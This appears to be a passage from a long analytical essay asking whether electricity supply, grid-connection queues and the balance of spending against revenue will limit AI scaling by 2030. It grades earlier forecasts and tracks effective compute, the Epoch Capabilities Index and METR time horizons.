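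A year later, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, revisited the question in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). The largest training runs then drew 100 to 150 MW, according to Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially*, and their peak power had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the remaining factor of 2.3 has come from better chips, longer runs and other savings.

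| Year | Largest training run at 2.2-fold growth a year | Largest single site in Epoch's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.2 to 0.3 GW | 1.0 GW, operating |
| 2028 | 1.1 to 1.6 GW | 2.3 GW, planned |
| 2030 | 5 to 8 GW | None of this size |

Developers have so far built ahead of this trend. Epoch has found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Companies do not usually devote a whole data centre to one training run, but these sites leave a good margin over the trend until then.

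The margin disappears between 2028 and 2030. To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the largest site would have to grow fourfold in the two years after Fairwater's completion. Epoch lists a site only once construction has begun, so its list may not yet include the sites of 2030. Construction schedules also slip. Epoch had expected Colossus 2 to have its 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, but in November the site was still at 946 MW, with completion projected for 2027. Trouble with chips or construction could explain the delay as easily as a power shortage.

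### The wait for a grid connection

Developers can build a data centre faster than utilities can build the lines to supply it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables doubled in three years. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

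Requests for grid connections greatly exaggerate how much power data centres will use. By August 2026, developers in Texas had asked to connect 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, although the state's record demand was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Many of the 1,800 projects had neither financing nor a tenant. Developers can also request power for the same project in several places and build wherever they get connected first. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*).

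Texas has tried to discourage such requests by charging for them. To enter the first group of projects the grid operator would study together, most developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A site that draws as much power as New Carlisle would have to post about $62 million, or 0.2% of what New Carlisle cost to build. A state law also makes large customers pay for most of the grid upgrades they require. Serious developers can easily afford these charges, so the wait is the greater obstacle.

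### Generating enough

Total electricity generation is unlikely to stop AI from scaling worldwide before 2030. The central projection in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) is that data centres' consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA's later *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the figure to 1,000 TWh, with AI-optimized centres accounting for about three quarters of the increase.

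The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that electricity consumption worldwide will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. At that rate, it grows as much every six months as data centre consumption will in five years.

The projection assumes that shortages limit data centre growth. The IEA says that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging make faster growth less likely before 2030. It says demand could be higher after that, as manufacturers expand. Satellite images show 93 specialized AI data centres whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete.

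Capacity figures look larger than consumption figures because data centres rarely draw as much power as they can. The world's data centres can draw about 120 GW, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. If data centres drew 120 GW all year, they would use 1,050 TWh, more than twice what they used in 2025.

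Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places than they do worldwide, so a region can run short even when its country has plenty overall. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now, a range 60% higher than EPRI's previous one. In Virginia their share is already above 25%, and EPRI expects it to reach 41% to 59%.

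New power plants will take time as well. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and buyers must wait several years for delivery, which could push some plants past 2030. By August 2026, American developers and utilities had planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centres, nearly as much as the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Data-centre companies have also signed agreements for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but the IEA doesn't expect the first of those before about 2030.

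### Ways round the grid

Many developers plan to generate their own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposed or current campuses above 100 MW, and the largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would run entirely off the grid. The IEA estimates that on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

A data centre that leaves the grid needs spare generators, because some will always be under repair and the load changes abruptly. AI servers can swing by more than half their rated power within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws. A site like New Carlisle would therefore need 1.6 to 2.1 GW of generators for a load of 1.24 GW. The turbines come from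 the same manufacturers that supply the utilities, so leaving the grid may not save time. Developers have proposed about 70 GW of on-site power, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp.

Batteries deal with the sudden swings and can carry a site through a brief shortage. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Because batteries have to be charged, they help with peaks in demand but not with an overall lack of generation.

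Flexible demand could bring more relief, because grid operators plan for a few hours of extreme demand each year. A data centre that agrees to shut down for 100 of those hours loses only about 1% of its computing time, and the operator may be able to connect it without waiting for a new line. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could accommodate up to 1,600 of the 2,500 GW now waiting, though that estimate covers every kind of project in the queue. Data centres have little experience of operating flexibly, and EPRI began its first field trials, in North Carolina, Arizona and Paris, in 2025.

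A developer can also spread a training run across several sites. Each site trains on a different part of the text, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model's parameters over fast data links. In Epoch's 2024 ranges, this raises the upper limit for one run from 5 GW to 45 GW. Training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of AI's power, and inference is even easier to divide than training because distant data centres can answer different customers' questions without exchanging data. A power limit at a single site therefore affects only part of what developers want to do.

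### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid, and halted new approvals until the audit was complete. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, water and electricity use, and plans to limit noise and traffic (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). Opposition to data centres had been growing all year in both Democratic and Republican communities.

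The order had large gaps. It exempted sites already approved and under construction, sites that generated all their own power, and parts of Texas outside the main grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). ERCOT, the grid's operator, had already planned to check the 250 to 300 projects in its first study group. It moved those checks forward and still aimed to finish the study by its original April 2027 deadline, according to KETR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

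In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. The regulator resumed normal review eight weeks later, on 16 November, after ERCOT finished collecting information about the projects' effects on their neighbours. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

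OpenAI's site in Abilene kept growing. Oracle, which is building it, had delivered six of the eight buildings by September, and Epoch estimates that the other two came online around 1 November. The site can now draw about 824 MW.

The grid pause was still in force in early December, and the audit was due on the 10th. Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. She takes office on 19 January 2027. Public distrust may also be hard to reduce, since only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their audit answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

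So far, the pause has delayed new connections by four months without stopping the sites nearest completion. A long moratorium under Hinojosa would be more serious, because developers must soon get approval for the sites they need in 2029 and 2030. They could build elsewhere, and EPRI finds that they are already moving towards states with available power, land and faster permits. Local refusal would limit AI as a whole only if many of those states refused at about the same time.

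### "Dig more coal"

Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's demand for electricity before. In "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" (Forbes, 31 May 1999), Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that creating, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data took about a pound of coal (reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, Mills and Lovins, 1999). A pound of coal yields roughly one kilowatt-hour, so by their estimate a gigabyte would have taken about 500 kilowatt-hours, more than an average American home uses in two weeks.

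The introduction to Mills and Lovins' exchange, which comes from the critics' side, says the forecast had the internet's share of American electricity rising from 8% in 1998 to 50% in 2008. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the starting figure against measurements. Their memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), found that Mills had overestimated some items more than tenfold and the total about eightfold. The internet's share was therefore about 1%, and the same growth would have brought it to only about 6% in 2008. In *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, the laboratory put the share for all American office equipment, online or not, at about 2%.

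The predicted surge never appeared in the national figures either. Koomey's *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* reports that electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the four years before, even though the economy grew faster. Mills still had defenders ten years later, including Lewis in *Mark Mills* (2009). They can say that computing did eventually become a large user of electricity, but its share in the United States today is 4% to 5%, still far from half.

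Huber and Mills wanted more power stations and weren't predicting that a lack of power would stop the internet. Following their advice would have meant building for demand that never came. Today's forecasters have better evidence, including satellite images, permits and chip shipments. But anyone who treats the 474 GW in the Texas queue as a forecast is overestimating demand, as Huber and Mills did in 1999.

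Efficiency is harder to predict. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while new uses such as video and long reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Heavier use has so far outweighed the savings, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

### A ceiling, a delay or a price

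Developers can afford to pay much more for electricity than they do now. If New Carlisle drew its full 1.24 GW all year at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity bill would be about $870 million. The site cost $35 billion to build, or $7 billion a year spread over five years, so doubling the price of electricity would raise its annual cost by only about 11%. Leaving the finished site idle for a year while it waited for a grid connection would waste about $7 billion, eight times its annual electricity bill. This is why developers will pay for inefficient gas generators if they can supply power sooner than the grid.

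However, paying more cannot shorten every wait. If more buyers bid for the same turbines, the price will rise before manufacturers can build more, and a higher bid will not give a town's residents a reason to accept a power line. Until about 2028, limited electricity supply seems likely mainly to raise costs for the largest developers, who already have sites under construction. Between 2028 and 2030, it could well delay the largest training runs.

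Growth in power for training will have to slow from its present rate before around 2034. If the largest run kept drawing 2.2 times as much power each year, it would by then need about 120 GW, as much as all the world's data centres can draw today. Training compute would still increase, but much more slowly. If power stopped growing altogether and run lengths stayed the same, chips improving at the historical rate would increase training compute by only about 28% a year, compared with the fivefold annual growth of recent years.

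| Test | Power may hold back the leading AI supercomputer by 2030 (Epoch AI, 2025) | Bottlenecks will moderate data centres' growth to about 1,000 TWh in 2030 (IEA, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | Met | Met |
| Paradigm scope | Met | Met |
| Timing precision | Met | Met |
| Deployment economics | Partly met | Partly met |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Open: the largest site draws about 1 GW, and none near 9 GW is under construction | Open |

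Both forecasts concern physical quantities that others can measure, and neither covers AI progress in general. Epoch's is unusually easy to check because a 9 GW site would be visible from space, though a developer could also reach 9 GW with several smaller sites. Epoch estimates the machine's cost, and the IEA says growth depends on investors' expectations of a return, but neither compares the cost with what customers would pay.

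The broader claim that electricity will stop AI scaling has no such date or boundary. To pass the scope test, its proponents would have to show that on-site generation, flexible connections, distributed training and more efficient chips will all fall short.

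## The claim that scaling costs will outrun revenue

Developers can outbid other buyers for chips and electricity only as long as someone funds them. Many people now expect funding to run out before chips or electricity do, because each round of scaling costs more than the last and customers may not pay enough to cover it.

### The loop that pays for scaling

A developer buys or rents chips, trains a better model on them and runs it for customers. Customers' payments cover part of the cost of the next round, and investors and lenders cover the rest because they expect larger payments later. The biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can also use profits from their older businesses.

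This loop can break while the models are still improving. Customers may agree that a new model is better but refuse to pay its price, as many did with GPT-4.5. A rival may sell the same ability for less before the developer earns back what it spent, much as cheap workstations took the market from Lisp machines. Lenders may also reduce their lending for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The forecasts of 2020 and 2022

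*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used 1,058 research papers to estimate how much compute it takes to reduce a model's errors. Its main example was ImageNet, a test in which a program names the object in a photograph. In one estimate, compute rose with the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate would take 512 times as much. Another estimate, based on the chips and hours that papers reported, gave a power of about 14.

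At the time, the best system had an error rate of 11.5% and cost roughly $1 million to train. Thompson's team projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. That matches the higher exponent, and the lower one gives a very different answer:

$$\left(\frac{11.5}{5}\right)^{14}\approx 116{,}000\qquad\qquad\left(\frac{11.5}{5}\right)^{9}\approx 1{,}800$$

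With the lower exponent, the same improvement would cost only about $2 billion. The team did not expect anyone to pay $100 billion. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was quickly becoming unsustainable and that researchers would need far more efficient methods.

Thompson told Synced (2020) that training costs would rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of millions or billions, and that fewer and fewer researchers would be able to continue. He was right about the cost, which Amodei put at $100 million for a leading model in 2024, and largely right about the researchers. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the AI100 panel's finding that a small number of American and Chinese organizations now dominate frontier development. But those organizations did find the money, and they spent it mostly on language models, which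 customers would pay for. The best ImageNet error rate, meanwhile, had fallen only to 8% or 9% by 2023.

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used for the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. In *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what this trend would cost at Google's cloud prices.

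| Date | Projected cost of the largest training run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of the economy |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

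Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break well before 2026 and might have broken already.

Forecasts that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months were right. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, pointed out that staying on that trend would already require about 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Epoch AI found that compute was doubling more slowly, about every six months. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known training run had used about a thousandth of the compute that the 3.4-month trend implied.

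Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend less on compute and more on better algorithms and specialized applications. That has not happened so far, because doubling every six months still means fourfold growth a year, and developers have kept up at least that pace. Lohn and Musser estimated GPT-4 quite well, guessing that it would take 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. Epoch later estimated that it took about half that much compute. They described $2 billion for a still larger model as within the means of a nation-state, but Amazon's New Carlisle data centre alone cost $35 billion.

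### Paying again for every answer

Ord's argument about revenue concerns the cost of running models. If training costs *F*, the developer sells *n* answers, and each answer costs *v* to produce, then

$$\text{average cost per answer}=\frac{F}{n}+v$$

A training run that costs $1 billion adds $1 to the cost of each answer if the developer sells a billion answers, but only 10 cents if it sells ten billion. More customers do not reduce *v*. Ord says the costs of longer reasoning therefore "can't be made up in volume".

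To find out how much of the recent improvement depends on *v*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its base. He first estimated how much better the reasoning model was when both wrote answers of the same length. He attributed that gain to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
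|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long and as expensive each time. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, so it doesn't show whether later reasoning models have the same split. If the split holds more widely, customers have to pay for most of the improvement again with every question.

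That can still be good business. Employers also pay for every hour of work, and a $50,000 answer is cheap if it replaces a $200,000 project. But the developer can charge high prices only for work that is worth that much to someone.

### How quickly the price falls

Epoch AI replies that the burden is temporary, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Developers lower the price by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better software and chips. Epoch imagines a task that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it. After two years, the same task would cost $500 if the price fell tenfold each year, or $2,000 if it fell fivefold.

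Epoch's measured example is closer to the slower rate. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5.2-fold a year. Price declines of 5 to 10 times a year would cancel the thirtyfold increase in Ord's example in 18 to 25 months.

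However, falling prices can hurt developers that have to recover their spending. If the price of an ability falls tenfold, customers must buy ten times as much to keep revenue level. Developers also have little time to charge the original price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. In July, Moonshot's release of its lower-cost Kimi K3 model set off a fall in AI shares, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Epoch's reply is therefore more reassuring for customers who can wait for lower prices than for developers that have to pay for data centres.

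### What a finished task costs

Ord and Epoch also disagree about what to compare over time. In a related essay, Ord looked at the cost of running models on tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch objects that every model he included was among the best available when it came out. His comparison therefore tracks the price of the newest abilities and leaves out how much cheaper each ability became afterwards.

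Price lists can't settle the matter. OpenAI charges more than six times as much per input token for GPT-6.2 Astra as it did for GPT-5. But the newer model could still be cheaper per task if it needs fewer tokens or fails less often. If a customer keeps trying until one attempt succeeds, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per finished task}=\frac{\text{cost of an attempt}+\text{cost of checking it}}{\text{chance of success}}$$

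Suppose a leading model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a small imitation costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time. If a program can check each attempt for free, a finished task costs about $11 with the leading model and $5 with the small one. If an employee has to spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to about $33 and $105, making the small model about three times as expensive.

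Epoch acknowledges part of this problem. Small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle but do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may fall faster than the cost of real work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle long tasks. A better test would follow the same paid jobs for several years and count failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

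### Spending and revenue in 2026

Spending figures are much more reliable than revenue figures. The large cloud companies are publicly traded and report their capital spending every quarter, although auditors fully check only the annual accounts. Epoch AI counted $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion it had projected in February.

OpenAI's finance chief said the company had passed $20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the past year's actual revenue. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* gives figures from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Axios and Reuters published higher figures later in 2026, based on unnamed sources.

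| Quantity | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $156 billion | Epoch AI's count |
| The same, all of 2026 | $770 billion | Epoch AI's projection |
| The same, 2027 | Over $1 trillion | Epoch AI's projection |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI's annual revenue, spring 2026 | About $25 billion | AI Index estimate |
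| OpenAI's annualized revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Anthropic's annual revenue, spring 2026 | About $19 billion | AI Index estimate |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, Reuters |

None of these revenue figures is audited. Anthropic's shares were trading on Nasdaq by December, so the company must publish audited accounts every year.

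Comparing one year's spending with one year's revenue is misleading because a data centre lasts several years. Spread over five years, $770 billion comes to $154 billion a year. That is still more than the two developers' combined annualized revenue of about $135 billion, which also has to cover electricity, staff and research. But the cloud companies use much of the new capacity for their own products and thousands of other customers, so the two developers don't have to pay for all of it.

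Revenue seems to be growing faster than spending. If Axios's sources are right, OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled in about nine months, while the cloud companies took three years to quadruple their spending. If capital spending grows 30% a year from $770 billion and the two developers' revenue triples each year from $135 billion, revenue would overtake spending in about two years, after the cloud companies had spent $1.8 trillion. If revenue only doubles each year, it would take about four years and $4.8 trillion. Investors are betting largely on which of these revenue growth rates will prove more accurate.

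### Strong demand and uncertain returns

Customers show little sign yet of losing interest. In an informal analysis, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. They warn that the two are hard to compare, but suggest that a shortage of compute is close or has already begun. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, told Investing News Network in March that this boom differs from the dot-com era because customers are using the new capacity.

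But customers may use AI heavily without getting their money's worth. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". It found that investment had surpassed that of earlier booms, but that the economic effect did not show up in national statistics or companies' returns. The Indian Express' *Could the AI bubble burst?* cites an MIT study that found no return at 95% of organizations, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment.

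The missing returns may only be delayed. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* notes that the benefits take time to appear in a company's income statement, and that attempts to measure them are often incomplete. A developer's revenue comes from its customers' spending, so it can grow for several years while customers experiment. It can't keep growing indefinitely unless most of them eventually gain more than they pay.

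Some of the demand may also depend on suppliers' money. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. The investor Michael Burry, who has bet against Nvidia, claims that suppliers fund almost all of its customers and that real end demand is "ridiculously small". "Almost all" seems too strong, since the largest cloud companies have very profitable businesses. His warning better fits young companies that depend on outside investment.

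The technology analyst Benedict Evans called AI spending "not an impossible amount of money", comparing it with the roughly $600 billion a year that oil and gas companies invest. Epoch projects that AI spending in 2026 will be well above that figure. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that only artificial general intelligence could justify the sums companies propose to spend over the coming decade.

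Borrowing has also become more expensive. Investing News Network reports that long-term US interest rates reached their highest level since 2002, and that the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time since 2023. Even if the cloud companies borrowed all $770 billion, each extra percentage point of interest would add $7.7 billion a year, about 5% of the equipment's $154 billion annual cost. So higher rates alone would probably slow building rather than stop it. A refusal to lend would be much more damaging, especially to developers without profits from other businesses.

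### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues: progress along current lines will become unaffordable (2020) | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Costs rose, but companies paid |
| Lohn and Musser: the 3.4-month doubling will end before 2026 (2022) | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Held |
| Lohn and Musser: progress will depend less on more compute (2022) | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly | Failed so far |
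| Ord: the cost of longer reasoning recurs with every use (2025) | Met | Met | Not met | Partly | Holds, though the cost of a given ability keeps falling |
| Cahn: only general intelligence would justify the planned investment (2025) | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Open |

Lohn and Musser had strong evidence for their claim that one very steep trend would end, but they didn't establish their other claim, that slower growth would be too slow to keep driving progress.

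None of these forecasts fully meets the test on economics. The earlier forecasts calculated the cost of training but not how much a better model might earn. Ord adds the cost of using the model but not the value of that use to customers. Cahn considers the return but doesn't say how much revenue would prove him wrong.

### A shortage of money or a technical limit

If training budgets stopped growing, compute would increase only as fast as chips became cheaper. Lohn and Musser considered cases in which compute per dollar doubles every two or every four years. A tenfold increase would then take about 7 or 13 years, compared with 17 months at the recent fivefold annual growth. This would slow scaling severely, but each larger run would still bring the improvement that the scaling law predicts. Under a technical limit, a developer could pay for a run ten times as large and get less improvement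 than the scaling law predicts.

The two would also have opposite effects on the market for chips. In a funding crisis, developers would cancel orders, some chips would sit idle, and the price of renting them would fall. Surviving companies could then train models cheaply. Similarly, most of the railway lines and fibre-optic cables remained in use after Britain's railway bubble burst in the 1840s and after the dot-com crash, according to The Indian Express. AI chips go out of date much sooner than railway tracks, but data-centre buildings and their grid connections would keep their value longer.

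A technical limit could also cause a shortage of money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees a "clear possibility" that progress will hit an unforeseen obstacle, Landymore reports. Many investors expect steady advances, so Bengio thinks such an obstacle could cause a financial crash, though he considers it unlikely.

In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm expects that companies will not recover their capital spending because, in his view, more data and chips cannot fundamentally improve language models "after a point". His forecast therefore depends on a technical claim, which a fall in AI shares would not confirm. Better evidence would be large training runs that fell short of their predicted gains before investors withdrew. If investors withdrew while training runs were still delivering the predicted gains, the cause would more likely be prices,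 debt or impatience.

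## Overall progress while single inputs tightened

Each claim so far is about one input, but the best systems depend on several, and developers can partly replace one with another. When OpenAI's larger pretraining runs looked like poor value in 2024, the company put more effort into reinforcement learning (RL). Its base models began to improve again in 2026.

A shortage of chips probably encouraged OpenAI's change of direction. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. To keep scaling at the pace of earlier GPT models, OpenAI would have needed a pretraining run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You thought this would occupy about half the chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. RL offered improvements for less compute, but to outsiders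 the decision looked much like a failure of pretraining.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and methods in a quantity called effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{physical compute}\times\text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency compares today's methods with those of a reference year. If better methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

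Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Efficiency is harder to measure. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

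Suppose the growth of compute halves, so that each doubling takes twice as long. Annual growth then falls from 5 to √5, or about 2.2. If efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, effective compute grows

$$5\times2.8\approx14\ \text{times a year before, and}\quad 2.24\times2.8\approx6.3\ \text{times a year after.}$$

On a logarithmic scale, this is 70% of the earlier pace (ln 6.3 / ln 14). An increase in effective compute that used to take 12 months would take about 17.

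| Assumption | Effective compute growth before | After compute growth halves | Pace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 14 times a year | 6.3 times | 70% |
| Compute 6 times, efficiency 1.8 times | 11 times | 4.4 times | 62% |
| Compute 4 times, efficiency 5.3 times | 21 times | 11 times | 77% |
| Central estimates, but efficiency growth halves too | 14 times | 3.8 times | 50% |

The last row matters because efficiency may depend on compute. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a shortage of chips also limits experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the 2012–2023 efficiency gains it can explain to the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with scale, so a developer whose compute stopped growing would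 have gained much less from the switch.

Compute growth may already have slowed without outsiders noticing. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. At the trend rate of fivefold growth a year, the record should have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total, but the leading developers no longer publish the figures that would show whether it did.

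### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the version Epoch published in 2025, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on its ability *c*, the benchmark's difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare models that took different tests. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the method with better estimates of uncertainty.

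The record rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Epoch AI says eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The record rose by about 32 points in the 23 months from o1 to Fable 5.2, or 16 to 17 points a year. Epoch's earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the previous rate. This measure shows no slowdown over the period in which people announced the end of pretraining.

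The index has no maximum, but it is calculated from benchmarks whose scores can't exceed 100%. Under its formula, a small improvement in ability raises a score of 98% only about a thirteenth as much as it raises a score of 50%. As models approach full marks, the index depends on the few tests that are still hard, and Epoch has to keep adding more hard tests.

If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, its growth would slow from 15 points a year to about 10 in the central example. Detecting that slowdown would take at least a year of new flagship models from several developers, because gains vary from release to release. The latest record added seven points in about two months.

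### METR's time horizons

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization's researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *b* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work reliably for five hours, or that it takes five hours to finish a task.

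| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR has since corrected its method, lowering recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. With the central example's 30% slowdown, horizons would double about every six months and grow roughly fourfold a year.

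A tenfold increase in the time horizon is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably made progress in 2024 look faster than it was, but it cannot explain the growth from 1 hour to at least 16, which took a little over a year.

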